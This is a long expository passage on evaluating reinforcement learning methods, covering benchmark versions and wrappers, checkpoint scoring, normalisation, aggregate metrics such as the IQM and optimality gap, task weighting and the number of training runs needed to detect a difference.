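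Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, trained three algorithms on the Gym and DeepMind versions of the task, with 30 seeds each. The algorithms were soft actor-critic (SAC) and two methods that build on it and also learn a model of the environment, MBPO and ALM. In Gym, the model-based methods did as well as SAC or better. On the DeepMind version, SAC made some progress, but the model-based methods earned no reward, and moderate tuning did not fix this. Voelcker and colleagues also ran the Gym version without ending episodes at a fall. MBPO then struggled, but SAC and ALM scored about as before, so the rule for ending episodes is not the main explanation for the difference between versions.

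That rule did matter for DIAYN, an algorithm that learns without a reward by looking for behaviours that a classifier can tell apart. In Gym, it produced varied hops and other movements. In the DeepMind version, it produced mostly motionless poses, because a fallen robot can hold a distinctive pose for the rest of the episode.

*Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) found the same pattern over more tasks. In Gym, MBPO and ALM beat the algorithms they were built on, but on seven of fifteen DeepMind tasks they did no better than an untrained policy. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) traced MBPO's failures to two design choices. The first was to have the model learn to predict the next state and the reward together. On these tasks, the difference in scale between them kept the model from learning the rewards. It predicted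 rewards near zero, so the policy, which trains mostly on the model's predictions, had almost no reward signal to learn from. The second was to have the model predict the change in state instead of the next state itself, which made its predictions more uncertain. With both choices corrected, MBPO beat SAC on all but the two Hopper tasks among the seven, and it kept its strong results in Gym.

MBPO's original advantage over SAC was therefore real but specific to Gym. Its developers could not have found the flaw by adding seeds, and perhaps not by adding more Gym tasks. The flaw showed up in tests on a second suite with different conventions.

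### Versions, wrappers and time limits

Differences like these can also arise between versions of a benchmark that share a name. Meta-World is a suite of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, scored by the percentage of attempts that succeed. Its maintainers later replaced all the training rewards without documenting the change. The reward for picking up and placing an object could reach about 1,200 per step in the old version, but is at most 10 in the new one. Later papers compared success rates from both versions. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, reran the methods with ten seeds. The table gives success rates on a set of ten tasks.

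| | Published | Rerun, old rewards | Rerun, new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 (old rewards) | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| MOORE | 88.7 (new rewards) | 61.4 | 83.2 |

MOORE's published lead of 17 points over Soft Modularization becomes a deficit of 1.7 when both methods use the new rewards. Most of the change comes from the rewards, but McLean and colleagues' version of MOORE also scored 5.5 points less than the published one, and with the published score MOORE would still lead by 3.8. On all 50 tasks, they list two results for their MOORE runs, 65.3 and 72.0, and Soft Modularization's 65.8 falls between them. The reruns therefore show that the large published gap was an artefact, but not which method is better.

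Maintainers of other suites number their versions. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* lists the corrections in the latest version of the Gym robots. In earlier versions, one robot's left foot had about twice the friction of its right, and robots received the bonus for staying upright even on steps when they had fallen. The Farama Foundation keeps older versions available so that researchers can reproduce old results, but warns that MuJoCo itself behaves slightly differently between releases. Users can also change the reward weights and the conditions that end an episode when they create an environment, so a name such as "Hopper-v5" does not fully specify a task.

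Wrappers, the code between the agent and the environment, also change tasks. In many Atari games the player has several lives, and a wrapper can end the episode when the player loses one. Castro found that this option has a large effect on DQN's scores. It is off by default in the popular libraries Dopamine and Gymnasium, but on by default in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3. Researchers who accept the defaults may therefore train on different tasks without knowing it.

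Most simulated tasks also stop after a fixed number of steps, which a training program can mistake for a real ending. Many algorithms estimate the value $V(s)$ of each state, meaning the discounted reward still to come, and move this estimate towards a target:

$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} r + \gamma V(s') & \text{if the episode could have continued from } s' \\ r & \text{if it really ended} \end{cases}$$

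With $\gamma = 0.99$, every state has a value of 100 for a robot that earns 1 point per step and could walk forever. If the episode times out at step 1,000, the correct target for that step is $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$, but a program that treats the timeout as a fall uses 1. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports significantly better performance when the program distinguishes timeouts from real terminations. If the deadline is part of the task, the remedy is instead to include the remaining time in the observation. If only one method's code handles timeouts correctly, the comparison partly measures that difference in code.

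### Memorised games and repeated actions

The original Atari console has no source of randomness, so the same sequence of actions always leads to the same result. A program can therefore get a high score by memorising a good sequence, without looking at the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute, which records every sequence it has tried and mostly repeats the best one. In an earlier evaluation, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

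Their remedy is called sticky actions. At every frame, the environment ignores the agent's new action with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous one. Agents usually choose an action for four frames at a time, so they lose a whole decision only once in $4^4 = 256$ times. This barely affects an agent that reacts to the screen, but it soon derails a memorised sequence:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
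|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Researchers had tried other forms of randomness. One was to begin each episode with a random number of idle steps, up to 30. The game is still deterministic after that, so methods like the Brute still do well, and on Freeway the idle steps have no effect. Another was to start from random points in games played by people. This tests more varied situations but changes the possible scores, since an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can no longer score the full 21 points. Replacing some actions with random ones prevents memorisation, but in Q*bert a single random jump can send the player off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent usually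 has time to correct course. Memorised action sequences have since become a problem for static computer tasks too.

### Training conditions and evaluation conditions

Machado and colleagues recommend choosing hyperparameters on a few training games and reporting results on the others, as the creators of the Atari benchmark originally did. Castro observes that many papers now tune and report on the same games. He recommends listing the games in both sets, ideally with none in common, and comparing algorithms only on the evaluation set. Comparing them on the tuning games favours whichever method has been adapted most closely to those games. Patterson and colleagues showed in simulations that the tuning set must still be large and varied enough.

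The rules of a task can also differ between training and evaluation. DQN's developers ended training episodes when the agent lost a life, but evaluated it on complete games. Castro likewise accepts that algorithms may train with different discount factors $\gamma$, as long as they are all evaluated with the same one. In general, researchers can treat changes to the training conditions as part of a method if they disclose the changes and evaluate every method under the same conditions.

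Castro also objects to ranking algorithms by their aggregate scores. He compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of Atari games and found that their order could change dramatically depending on the subset. He argues that an overall ranking reflects many arbitrary choices, because the best hyperparameters and the necessary length of training also vary between games. He would rather researchers analysed each game separately.

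The MBPO results support him, since an average over both suites would have hidden a complete failure on some tasks. But results for single games are noisy. If two methods are equally good on all 57 games, testing each game at a 5 percent false-positive rate will show a difference on about three of them. And someone who must choose one method for an unfamiliar task has little use for 57 separate results. Publishing the score for every task alongside any aggregate lets readers see failures on particular tasks and compare the methods overall.

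### Environments with a known best policy

On ordinary benchmarks nobody knows the highest achievable return, so the best method in a table could be nearly perfect or very poor. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by choosing a solution first and then constructing an environment in which it is optimal.

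The environment moves from state $s$ to $f(s) + g(s)a + w$, where $a$ is the action and $w$ is random noise. The agent tries to minimise a cost. The lowest possible expected cost from each state, $V^*(s)$, satisfies

$$V^*(s) = \min_a \left\{\text{cost}(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(f(s) + g(s)a + w)\right]\right\}$$

Ibrahim and colleagues choose $V^*$ and solve for $f$, whereas normally $f$ is given and $V^*$ is unknown. For example, suppose there is one state variable, with $g = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, a cost of $s^2 + a^2$ per step and no noise, and the solution should be $V^*(s) = 2s^2$. The equation then holds for $f(s) = 1.247s$, a system that drifts away from zero without control, and the best action is $a = -0.802s$. From $s = 1$, the agent incurs a cost of $1 + 0.643$ and moves to 0.445. The discounted future cost from there is $0.9 \times 2 \times 0.445^2 = 0.357$, so the total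 is 2, which matches $V^*(1)$. Noise of a constant size only adds a constant to $V^*$.

With several state variables, the equation leaves the direction of $f(s)$ open. Ibrahim and colleagues use this freedom to add rotations that depend on the state, which make the system nonlinear and harder to learn. They built jointed arms and vehicles this way and tested five algorithms on them, all with the same starting states and the same noise. For the arms, the average costs as multiples of the lowest possible cost were:

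| | Random starts | One fixed start |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 60 | 1,500 |
| SAC | 170 | 1,500 |
| PPO | 330 | 66 |
| DDPG | 2,300 | 650 |
| A2C | 2,400 | 1,100 |

TD3 drops from first place to last when every episode begins in the same state. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that random starts give TD3 more varied experience to replay. PPO's lead with a fixed start is well outside the confidence intervals, but with random starts the intervals for TD3 and PPO overlap. These intervals come from resampling only the evaluation trials. PPO also came first on the vehicles, where it had a much larger training budget than TD3 and SAC.

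An ordinary benchmark would have shown the change in ranking, but not that even the winners cost about 60 times as much as necessary. JumpStart's optimality gap could not show this either, because the policy that produced the data may be far from optimal.

Environments built this way are less realistic. The effect of an action must be proportional to its size, the noise must be Gaussian and independent from step to step, and costs must be quadratic. The environments cannot include limits that the system must never cross. The arms also move according to whatever $f$ makes the chosen solution optimal, which only resembles the physics of a real arm. Such environments are useful for measuring how far an algorithm falls short of the optimum and under what conditions, but success on them is weak evidence about real robots.

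### Fixing the task list in advance

Researchers who choose tasks after seeing results can produce a favourable ranking without intending to, for instance by dropping a task that "didn't work". They can prevent this by settling the following points before the first comparison:

1. Write down the kind of task the claim is about, including the source of the data for offline methods. "Arms trained on human demonstrations" is specific enough to check, while "robotics" is not.
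2. List every available task that fits. If there are too many to run, group them by features that could affect the ranking, such as data source or type of reward, and draw from each group at random with a recorded seed. Include a second suite if one exists.
3. State any grounds for exclusion in terms that favour no method. Omi and colleagues, for example, left out environments that every method solved easily.
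4. Set aside separate tasks for tuning.
5. Record the versions of the environment, simulator and libraries, all wrappers, the time limit and its treatment in training, the starting states and the source of randomness. Evaluate every method under these conditions.
6. Decide how to weight the tasks, and publish the whole plan with a date.
7. Report every task on the list, including failures, and label later additions as such. Then repeat the ranking on random subsets of the tasks and report how often the winner changes. This requires no further training.

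## Choosing the score and combining scores across tasks

After fixing the tasks and conditions, researchers still have to reduce each training run to a score and combine the scores across tasks. There are several reasonable ways to do each, and the choice can change the ranking of methods that perform about equally well.

### Scoring a single run

Suppose a simulated robot earns one point for every metre it walks along a 100-metre corridor. Ten times during training, researchers save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the policy as it stands at that moment, and measure its average return. Two invented runs look like this:

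| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 85 | 92 | 90 | 75 | 50 | 40 | 37 |
| Run 2 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 55 | 63 | 70 | 74 | 77 | 79 | 80 |

Run 1 learns quickly, and then its performance collapses. Its last policy walks the whole corridor in 30 percent of episodes and falls after 10 metres in the rest. Run 2 improves slowly, and in every episode its last policy trips over the same step 80 metres along.

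| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final return | 37 | 80 |
| Average of the last five checkpoints | 58.4 | 76 |
| Best return during training | 92 | 80 |
| Average over training | 60.9 | 58.8 |
| Final success rate (reached the end) | 30% | 0% |

The final return measures the performance someone gets by training for the planned time and then installing the result. The average over training suits an agent that learns on the job, where poor performance in the first weeks matters. Patterson and colleagues point out that this average should use the returns the agent received while exploring. Pausing to test the current policy, as in the example, leaves out any performance lost to exploration. The average also omits the shape of the curve, so a reader can't tell from 60.9 that Run 1 collapsed.

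A success rate is the share of episodes that reach a stated goal. It is easy to understand but depends heavily on where the goal is set. If success meant walking 75 metres, Run 2 would score 100 percent and Run 1 would still score 30 percent.

Final returns can also depend on luck when performance fluctuates. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) warns that neither the best nor the last return may be a good indicator for offline algorithms, because their training is fairly unstable. Averaging several late checkpoints reduces the noise. *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) more cautiously pools the evaluations from the last tenth of training over five seeds and reports their tenth percentile, the level that 90 percent of them exceed. The reasoning is that offline practitioners cannot tell when to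 stop training, so they deploy the policy from some arbitrary point and risk getting a bad one.

### Why the best checkpoint flatters unstable methods

Reporting the best checkpoint is the same error as scoring a hyperparameter search by its luckiest run. *BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, describes a typical case of 20 checkpoints, each tested on 100 episodes. If a method's true success rate is 50 percent at every checkpoint, chance alone gives the measured rates a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the best of the 20 will average about 59 percent. If a second method's true rate also averages 50 percent but varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 10 points, its best measured rate will average about 71 percent.

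Retesting the chosen checkpoints on new episodes would bring the stable method back to 50 percent and the unstable one to about 67. The remaining 17-point gap is a real improvement, but only for a user who can run 2,000 test episodes to find the right checkpoint.

Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of score changed the ranking of methods on the task of moving a single plate. Among the methods with three training runs, ACT had the highest average peak, while Diffusion Policy, another imitation method, had the highest average over the last five checkpoints. They use the last five checkpoints in their main comparison because picking the peak would mean consulting the test episodes.

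The problem is worse when the methods in a table are scored by different rules. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found such a case on the Atari benchmark with 100,000 interactions, which they describe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. The developers of the CURL algorithm had reported its maximum score over ten evaluations during training and compared it with the end-of-training score of DER, the retuned Rainbow of van Hasselt and colleagues. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by its maximum too, its result was far above CURL's published one. Their own runs strongly supported DER as the better algorithm.

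Some papers disclose the practice. *Boosting Continuous Control with Consistency Policy* (2023) lists both "best" and "final" scores for its methods but uses the best ones for comparison. It notes that the two differ when training collapses. *Goal-Conditioned Predictive Coding for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes the best of the last five checkpoints for each seed. This can give higher scores than earlier papers reported, so the paper reruns most of the baselines under the same rule.

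Selecting a checkpoint is legitimate when the selection is part of the method and uses separate data. *For SALE* (2023) builds selection into its algorithm, TD7, which runs a few assessment episodes during training and scores each policy by its worst episode to penalise instability. A fair comparison would count those episodes towards TD7's training budget. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which studies language-model agents that work in a command-line terminal, selects every method's checkpoint on validation tasks and uses the test benchmark only for the final scores. A baseline that deteriorates late in training can therefore still be tested using an earlier, better checkpoint.

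### Safety and cost beside the return

Two policies can also earn the same return by behaving differently. Suppose a delivery robot gains one point per metre and loses five for each collision with a pedestrian. A policy that covers 100 metres with four collisions has a return of 80, and so does one that covers 80 metres with none. These returns are equal because somebody set the penalty at five points, and they may have chosen that value only because training worked well with it.

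Researchers should report violations separately whenever a user would not accept the rate at which the reward trades violations for speed, especially when no gain in speed could justify exceeding a limit. They should also separately report harms that the reward omits, and effects such as energy use or wear that may be greater for one method than another. They should report the number of violations alongside the distance traveled or the number of episodes, since a policy may have few violations only because it barely moves.

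Averages can hide harm even without any explicit penalty. Patterson and colleagues note that in medical treatment, very good outcomes for some patients can raise the average while others do very badly. They suggest reporting the worst case during the evaluation phase for such applications. They suggest the same for an agent learning to land a helicopter, since it should never crash after training.

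### Normalisation and its reference points

Returns on different tasks have different units, so researchers rescale them before averaging. The usual formula is

$$x = \frac{G - G_{\text{random}}}{G_{\text{ref}} - G_{\text{random}}}$$

where $G$ is the policy's return, $G_{\text{random}}$ is the return of random actions and $G_{\text{ref}}$ is that of a human player or an expert policy. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and a score of 1 matches the reference. On a single task, changing the reference cannot change the order of the methods, provided that it stays above the random level. Across tasks it can, because dividing by a large number makes a task count for less. In this invented example, random play scores 0 on both games, an average human scores 100 on both, and the human records are 1,000 and 200.

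| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores on games 1 and 2 | 400, 100 | 200, 180 |
| Relative to an average human | 4.0, 1.0 | 2.0, 1.8 |
| Mean | **2.5** | 1.9 |
| Relative to the human record | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.9 |
| Mean | 0.45 | **0.55** |

Agarwal and colleagues use the average human as the reference for their main Atari results. Agents usually play for 30 minutes per evaluation, while record holders played for many hours, so human records are a poor reference for these evaluations.

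The definition of "expert" can also vary. In JumpStart, Omi and colleagues use the policy that produced the data as the expert, so two datasets from the same robot can have different references. If random actions earn 100 points and the datasets average 1,100 and 3,100, a policy with a return of 2,100 scores 2.0 on the first dataset and 0.67 on the second.

Some papers divide each score by a baseline's score. On Procgen, a suite of 16 video games, the convention was to divide by PPO's score. Agarwal and colleagues found that the resulting scores had a heavy tail, so the mean depended mostly on a few games. They recommend using the estimated minimum and maximum of each game as references, which also allows comparisons with methods that do not build on PPO. Any score normalized between two references becomes unstable when the references are close together, because small differences in return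 then become large differences in score.

### Mean, median, IQM and the alternatives

Suppose method A has normalised scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 8.0 on eight tasks, with one run per task, and method B scores 0.7 on all of them. The table shows five measures of these scores, using Agarwal and colleagues' definitions.

| Measure | Calculation | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average the scores over all tasks | **1.35** | 0.70 |
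| Median | Take the middle value of the task averages | 0.45 | **0.70** |
| Interquartile mean (IQM) | Drop the lowest and highest quarter of runs, then average the rest | 0.45 | **0.70** |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | Average the shortfall from a target, here 1 | 0.525 | **0.30** |
| Probability of improvement | Find the chance that a run of one method beats a run of the other on the same task, then average over tasks | 0.19 | **0.81** |

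A wins only on the mean, and only because of its last task, without which its mean would be 0.4. Similarly, on Atari, the algorithms DreamerV2 and M-IQN scored more than 50 times the human level on the game James Bond. With 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds 0.9 to the mean, almost as much as human-level play on every game would.

The median and the IQM happen to agree here, but a change in scores can affect them differently. If A's three lowest scores fell to zero, its median would still be 0.45, while its IQM would drop to 0.375. When there are several runs per task, the IQM pools all the scores before trimming. With ten runs on each of 26 games, it drops the 65 lowest and the 65 highest of 260 scores. The IQM varies less than the median when researchers repeat an experiment with new seeds, so its confidence intervals are narrower.

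The optimality gap for $n$ scores and a target $\gamma$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(\gamma - x_i,\, 0)$$

Scores above the target are counted as equal to it, so A's 8.0 counts as 1.0. This makes sense if 1 means "good enough", but the choice of target needs a justification. With any target between 2.8 and 8, A would have the smaller gap. Agarwal and colleagues suggest plotting the gap for a range of targets when there is no obvious choice.

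To calculate the probability of improvement, researchers compare every run of one method with every run of the other on each task and count a tie as half a win. A beats B on one task and ties on another, which gives 1.5 out of 8, or 0.19. The measure ignores the size of the differences, so a method that is 1 percent better everywhere gets the same result as one that is twice as good. It is useful for exposing exaggerated claims. On Procgen, UCB-DrAC had been reported as an improvement over PLR but had only a 40 to 50 percent chance of beating it.

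A performance profile avoids compressing the results into one number. It plots the share of runs that score above each threshold $\tau$:

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

where $M$ is the number of tasks, $N$ the number of runs on each, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At a threshold of 0.5, the profile is 3/8 for A and 1 for B. From 0.7 upwards it is 1/8 for A, until the threshold reaches 8, and 0 for B. If one curve is above the other everywhere, that method wins on every reasonable summary of the pooled scores. More often the curves cross, and the crossing shows why the summaries disagree. On Atari, an algorithm called IQN was ahead of Rainbow at thresholds of at least twice the human score and behind it at lower ones.

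In JumpStart, two of the recommended measures also rank methods differently. On its simulated walking robots, IQL had the best IQM, but ACT had the best optimality gap.

### When the discarded runs are the important ones

The IQM can ignore failures, which is a weakness for anyone who needs a method to work every time. If one method scores 0.9 on six tasks and 0 on two, and another scores 0.8 on all eight, the IQM is 0.9 for the first and 0.8 for the second, because trimming removes both failures. The means are 0.675 and 0.8, which reverses the ranking. Jordan and colleagues (2024) use the mean because they argue that identifying algorithms that work reliably on each problem requires a measure that includes the lower tail.

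A summary score can also hide failures within a single task. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30 percent of the PPO runs failed. A confidence interval around the IQM does not show these failures, because it describes uncertainty about the middle of the distribution and shrinks as researchers add runs. Even the range within one standard deviation of the mean did not include the failed runs. Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, divided by the range of possible scores.

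Agarwal and colleagues have a partial answer, because they never proposed the IQM as the only measure. They recommend performance profiles for showing variation, and the optimality gap includes every failure. The gap is 0.325 for the first method above and 0.2 for the second, so the reliable method scores better. They also suggest the average of the worst quarter of runs, which is 0 for the first method and 0.8 for the second. This answer only works when a paper reports these other measures.

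The mean is not an ideal measure of reliability either. On a scale without an upper limit, one very high score can offset many failures, as in the example of A and B, so the optimality gap is safer. When scores cannot exceed 1 and the target is 1, the gap equals one minus the mean, so it doesn't matter which is used.

### How much each task should count

An average over tasks usually weights each task equally, so whoever chooses the tasks decides how much each kind of task counts. Suppose method X scores 0.9 on a jumping task and 0.4 on a puzzle, and method Y scores 0.5 and 0.7. X leads by 0.65 to 0.60. If a second, nearly identical puzzle is added, Y leads by 0.63 to 0.57, even though the new puzzle provides no new information about either method.

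Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, propose a remedy called Nash averaging. They treat the score table as a game in which one player picks a mixture of methods to get a high score and an opponent picks a mixture of tasks to keep it low. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing their own mixture, and the opponent's mixture gives the task weights. In the example, the jumping task gets a weight of 3/7 and the puzzle 4/7, and both methods score 0.614. Adding a copy of the puzzle would split the 4/7 between the two copies and leave the scores unchanged.

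Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to 20 agents on 54 Atari games and found that human players tied for first place with the best programs. They concluded that the usual claims of better-than-human performance came from a suite with too many games that suit current programs. The tie is weak evidence that humans and the best programs were equally good overall, because every agent with a positive weight at the equilibrium ties for first by construction, as X and Y do. It shows only that humans were still hard to replace on some games.

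The weights also depend on which agents are in the table, and Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that users may have good reason to disagree with the weighting. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the method may judge agents on just a few tasks and cannot mark some tasks as more important. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) tries a variant on Atari that replaces each score with one of four grades, based on the agent's quartile on that game. This removes the need to normalise scores but discards how much agents with the same grade differ.

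Jordan and colleagues extend the game to the choice of reference in normalisation. They score algorithm $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_{j}\sum_{k} q_{j,k}\,\mathbb{E}\left[g_j(X_{i,j}, k)\right]$$

In words, they take the algorithm's result $X_{i,j}$ on task $j$, express it relative to a reference algorithm $k$, multiply its expected value by the weight $q_{j,k}$ of that pair, and add up all the pairs. The opponent now chooses both the tasks and the reference algorithms, so no algorithm can come first merely because its developers picked a convenient suite or reference. This adds uncertainty, because researchers have to estimate the weights from the same noisy runs. With 100 seeds per task, the average confidence interval was 0.183 wide, compared with 0.150 for equal weights. Narrowing it to 0.150 would take roughly 50% more seeds.

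An evaluation for a particular use should weight each task by how often it will arise. If a lift controller will spend a fifth of its time on the morning rush, that scenario should get a fifth of the weight. Game-theoretic weights are more useful for checking a general claim, since they show whether a method's lead depends on the mix of tasks.

### What papers report in 2026

Papers vary widely in which scores they report. According to Tanaka and Mahmood, confidence intervals around the IQM are now among the most popular ways to express uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning. In *ReBRAC-v2*, Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026) report the performance profile, median, IQM, mean and probability of improvement for their new version of ReBRAC. The new version ranks first on the profile and all three averages, so its lead does not depend on which of them is chosen. *SUN* (2026), a study of exploration,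 reports the IQM and probability of improvement in the main text and the median, mean and optimality gap in an appendix. The same method ranks first on all four aggregate scores, but the order of the other methods differs, partly because the IQM trims seeds that still affect the mean and median.

Zhang and colleagues use a plain average over nine tasks, with standard errors from three runs for most of the learned methods. Their highest-scoring method, a pretrained model called π0.5, had only one training run per task. Single training runs are common for large models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) audited 42 papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found evidence of repeated training in 1 of 15 papers on reasoning and 9 of the other 27, which mostly concern agents. *Credit Where It Matters* reports a standard deviation over three rounds of evaluation and states that it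 describes a fixed checkpoint, so it does not measure variation between training runs.

### Signs that the metric came after the results

A researcher who can choose among four ways to score a run, three reference points and four ways to average has 48 possible headline numbers. If two methods are nearly equal, some of the 48 will probably favour the new one. Patterson and colleagues accept that researchers will look at many metrics while exploring, but warn against searching for one that makes their own algorithm win. They recommend settling on the metric after the exploratory phase, then running the final comparison on additional or different environments.

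Readers cannot observe this search, but it often leaves signs in the paper. The main table may use a different metric from the ablations, or from earlier papers on the same benchmark, without an explanation. A caption may include the word "best" or "peak", or the paper may not specify which checkpoint was scored. Oddly specific values, such as a success threshold of 83 percent or an average over the last seven checkpoints, are also worth questioning. The best evidence against such a search is a dated plan that names both the metric and the tasks. The next best is the use of a standard metric that the authors did not choose.

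The most useful check is whether the winner changes under a different measure. If the paper lists scores for each task, a reader can calculate the median, the optimality gap and an approximate IQM in a few minutes. If the winner does change, the paper needs to argue why its chosen measure suits the claim.

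## Choosing the number of training runs and testing the difference

Even a well-chosen score comes from a limited number of training runs, and another set of runs would give a different value. Researchers need to know how large a gap between methods chance alone could produce, and how many runs it takes to detect a gap that matters to them.

### One algorithm that beat itself

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on the simulated robot HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves were so far apart that they seemed to come from different algorithms. A t-test over all of training gave p = 0.0016, where p is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there is no real difference.

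Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and a test at the 5 percent level should find a difference in about six of them. One striking split therefore shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often they do.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds*, measured how often a test finds a difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. They first compared two groups of five runs, all using the same DDPG code on the same robot, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). They then repeatedly drew two random groups from a set of 42 DDPG runs and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, a standard t-test gave a false positive slightly more than 5 percent of the time, and a bootstrap test about 10 percent of the time. Most of these tests were therefore correct, but a field that publishes hundreds of comparisons, and prefers those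 with a winner, will accumulate many false results.

Henderson and colleagues also found papers that ran an algorithm many times and averaged only the best few runs. If researchers keep the best five of ten runs and the results are normally distributed, the average will be about 0.74 standard deviations too high.

### Runs and rollouts

More rollouts per policy cannot make up for too few training runs. Suppose an algorithm's policies have true success rates that average 50 percent and vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. Researchers train three policies and test each on 100 rollouts. The standard error of the overall average (the standard deviation of that average if they repeated the experiment many times) is 6.5 points. Testing each policy on 10,000 rollouts would reduce it to 5.8 points. Training six policies instead of three, with 100 rollouts each, would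 reduce it to 4.6.

A worse mistake is to treat the 300 rollouts as 300 independent results, which gives a standard error of 2.9 points. Comparing two identical algorithms this way would give a false positive about 38 percent of the time.

*Why2Speak* (2026) compares two training rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, by how strongly a policy's behaviour depends on its reasoning. The three runs with the accuracy reward gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the three with the faithfulness reward gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. All six effects, including the negative one, were statistically significant by the tests within their own runs. But the difference between the two rewards' averages is 0.056, about as large as its standard error, so three runs per reward provide almost no evidence that the rewards differ.

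Training adds more variation in some settings than in others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a language model changing only the seed, as a control for all its other comparisons. The variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that papers usually report, so error bars that include only sampling variance would be about 1.7 times too narrow. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot policies, four SmolVLA policies trained on the same 50 demonstrations succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 attempts, mainly because some often failed to start moving. Policies trained with ACT differed no more between seeds than chance in the rollouts would explain.

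*Beyond Success Rates* (2026) describes seed variance as small in four simulated offline tasks. The average variances it lists correspond to standard deviations of 5 to 7 percentage points. These deviations are small compared with the differences between hyperparameter settings that the paper studied, but more than enough to hide a two-point improvement.

*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained agents on three independent batches of data with eight seeds per batch, and found that the seed explained at most 10 percent of the variance. Seeds may still matter more than this figure suggests, because it includes only the effects a seed has consistently across all three batches. If a seed helps with one batch and hurts with another, that variation is counted in the residual, although anyone who reran the training would still experience it. The more useful finding is that the batch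 of data also mattered, which researchers cannot detect by changing only the seed.

On the hardest task in that study, about 40 percent of runs ended near a success rate of 0.09 and 60 percent near 0.80. With this split, all three runs of a typical small experiment would land in the same group 28 percent of the time. The researchers would then see nearly identical scores and conclude that the method is stable.

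### How many runs a given difference requires

The usual calculation starts from the difference a study should be able to detect. Suppose both methods have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, and each is run $n$ times. The difference between their averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A test at the 5 percent level declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen in 80 percent of experiments, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. If $d$ is the true gap divided by $\sigma$, this gives

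$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. The table compares the formula with simulations of normally distributed results from *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019). The last four columns show how often Welch's t-test detected the difference.

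| True difference ($d$) | Runs per method by the formula | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 5% | 9% | 19% | 34% |
| 1 | 16 | 12% | 27% | 55% | 86% |
| 2 | 4 | 37% | 77% | 99% | – |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed because it treats $\sigma$ as known. Researchers have to estimate $\sigma$ from the same few runs, so the t-test requires a larger difference, which rises from 1.96 standard errors to 2.31 with five runs per method and 2.78 with three. An exact calculation gives 64, 17 and 6 runs instead of 63, 16 and 4.

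Five runs per method can therefore reliably detect only differences of about two standard deviations. *What Broke & Why* measured a standard deviation of five percentage points for language models, so five runs would reliably detect only gains of about ten points or more. Detecting a five-point gain takes 16 runs per method, and a three-point gain takes 44. In one of Henderson and colleagues' five-run comparisons, ACKTR scored 44 percent higher than DDPG on average, but the 95 percent confidence interval ranged from 81 percent lower to 112 percent higher.

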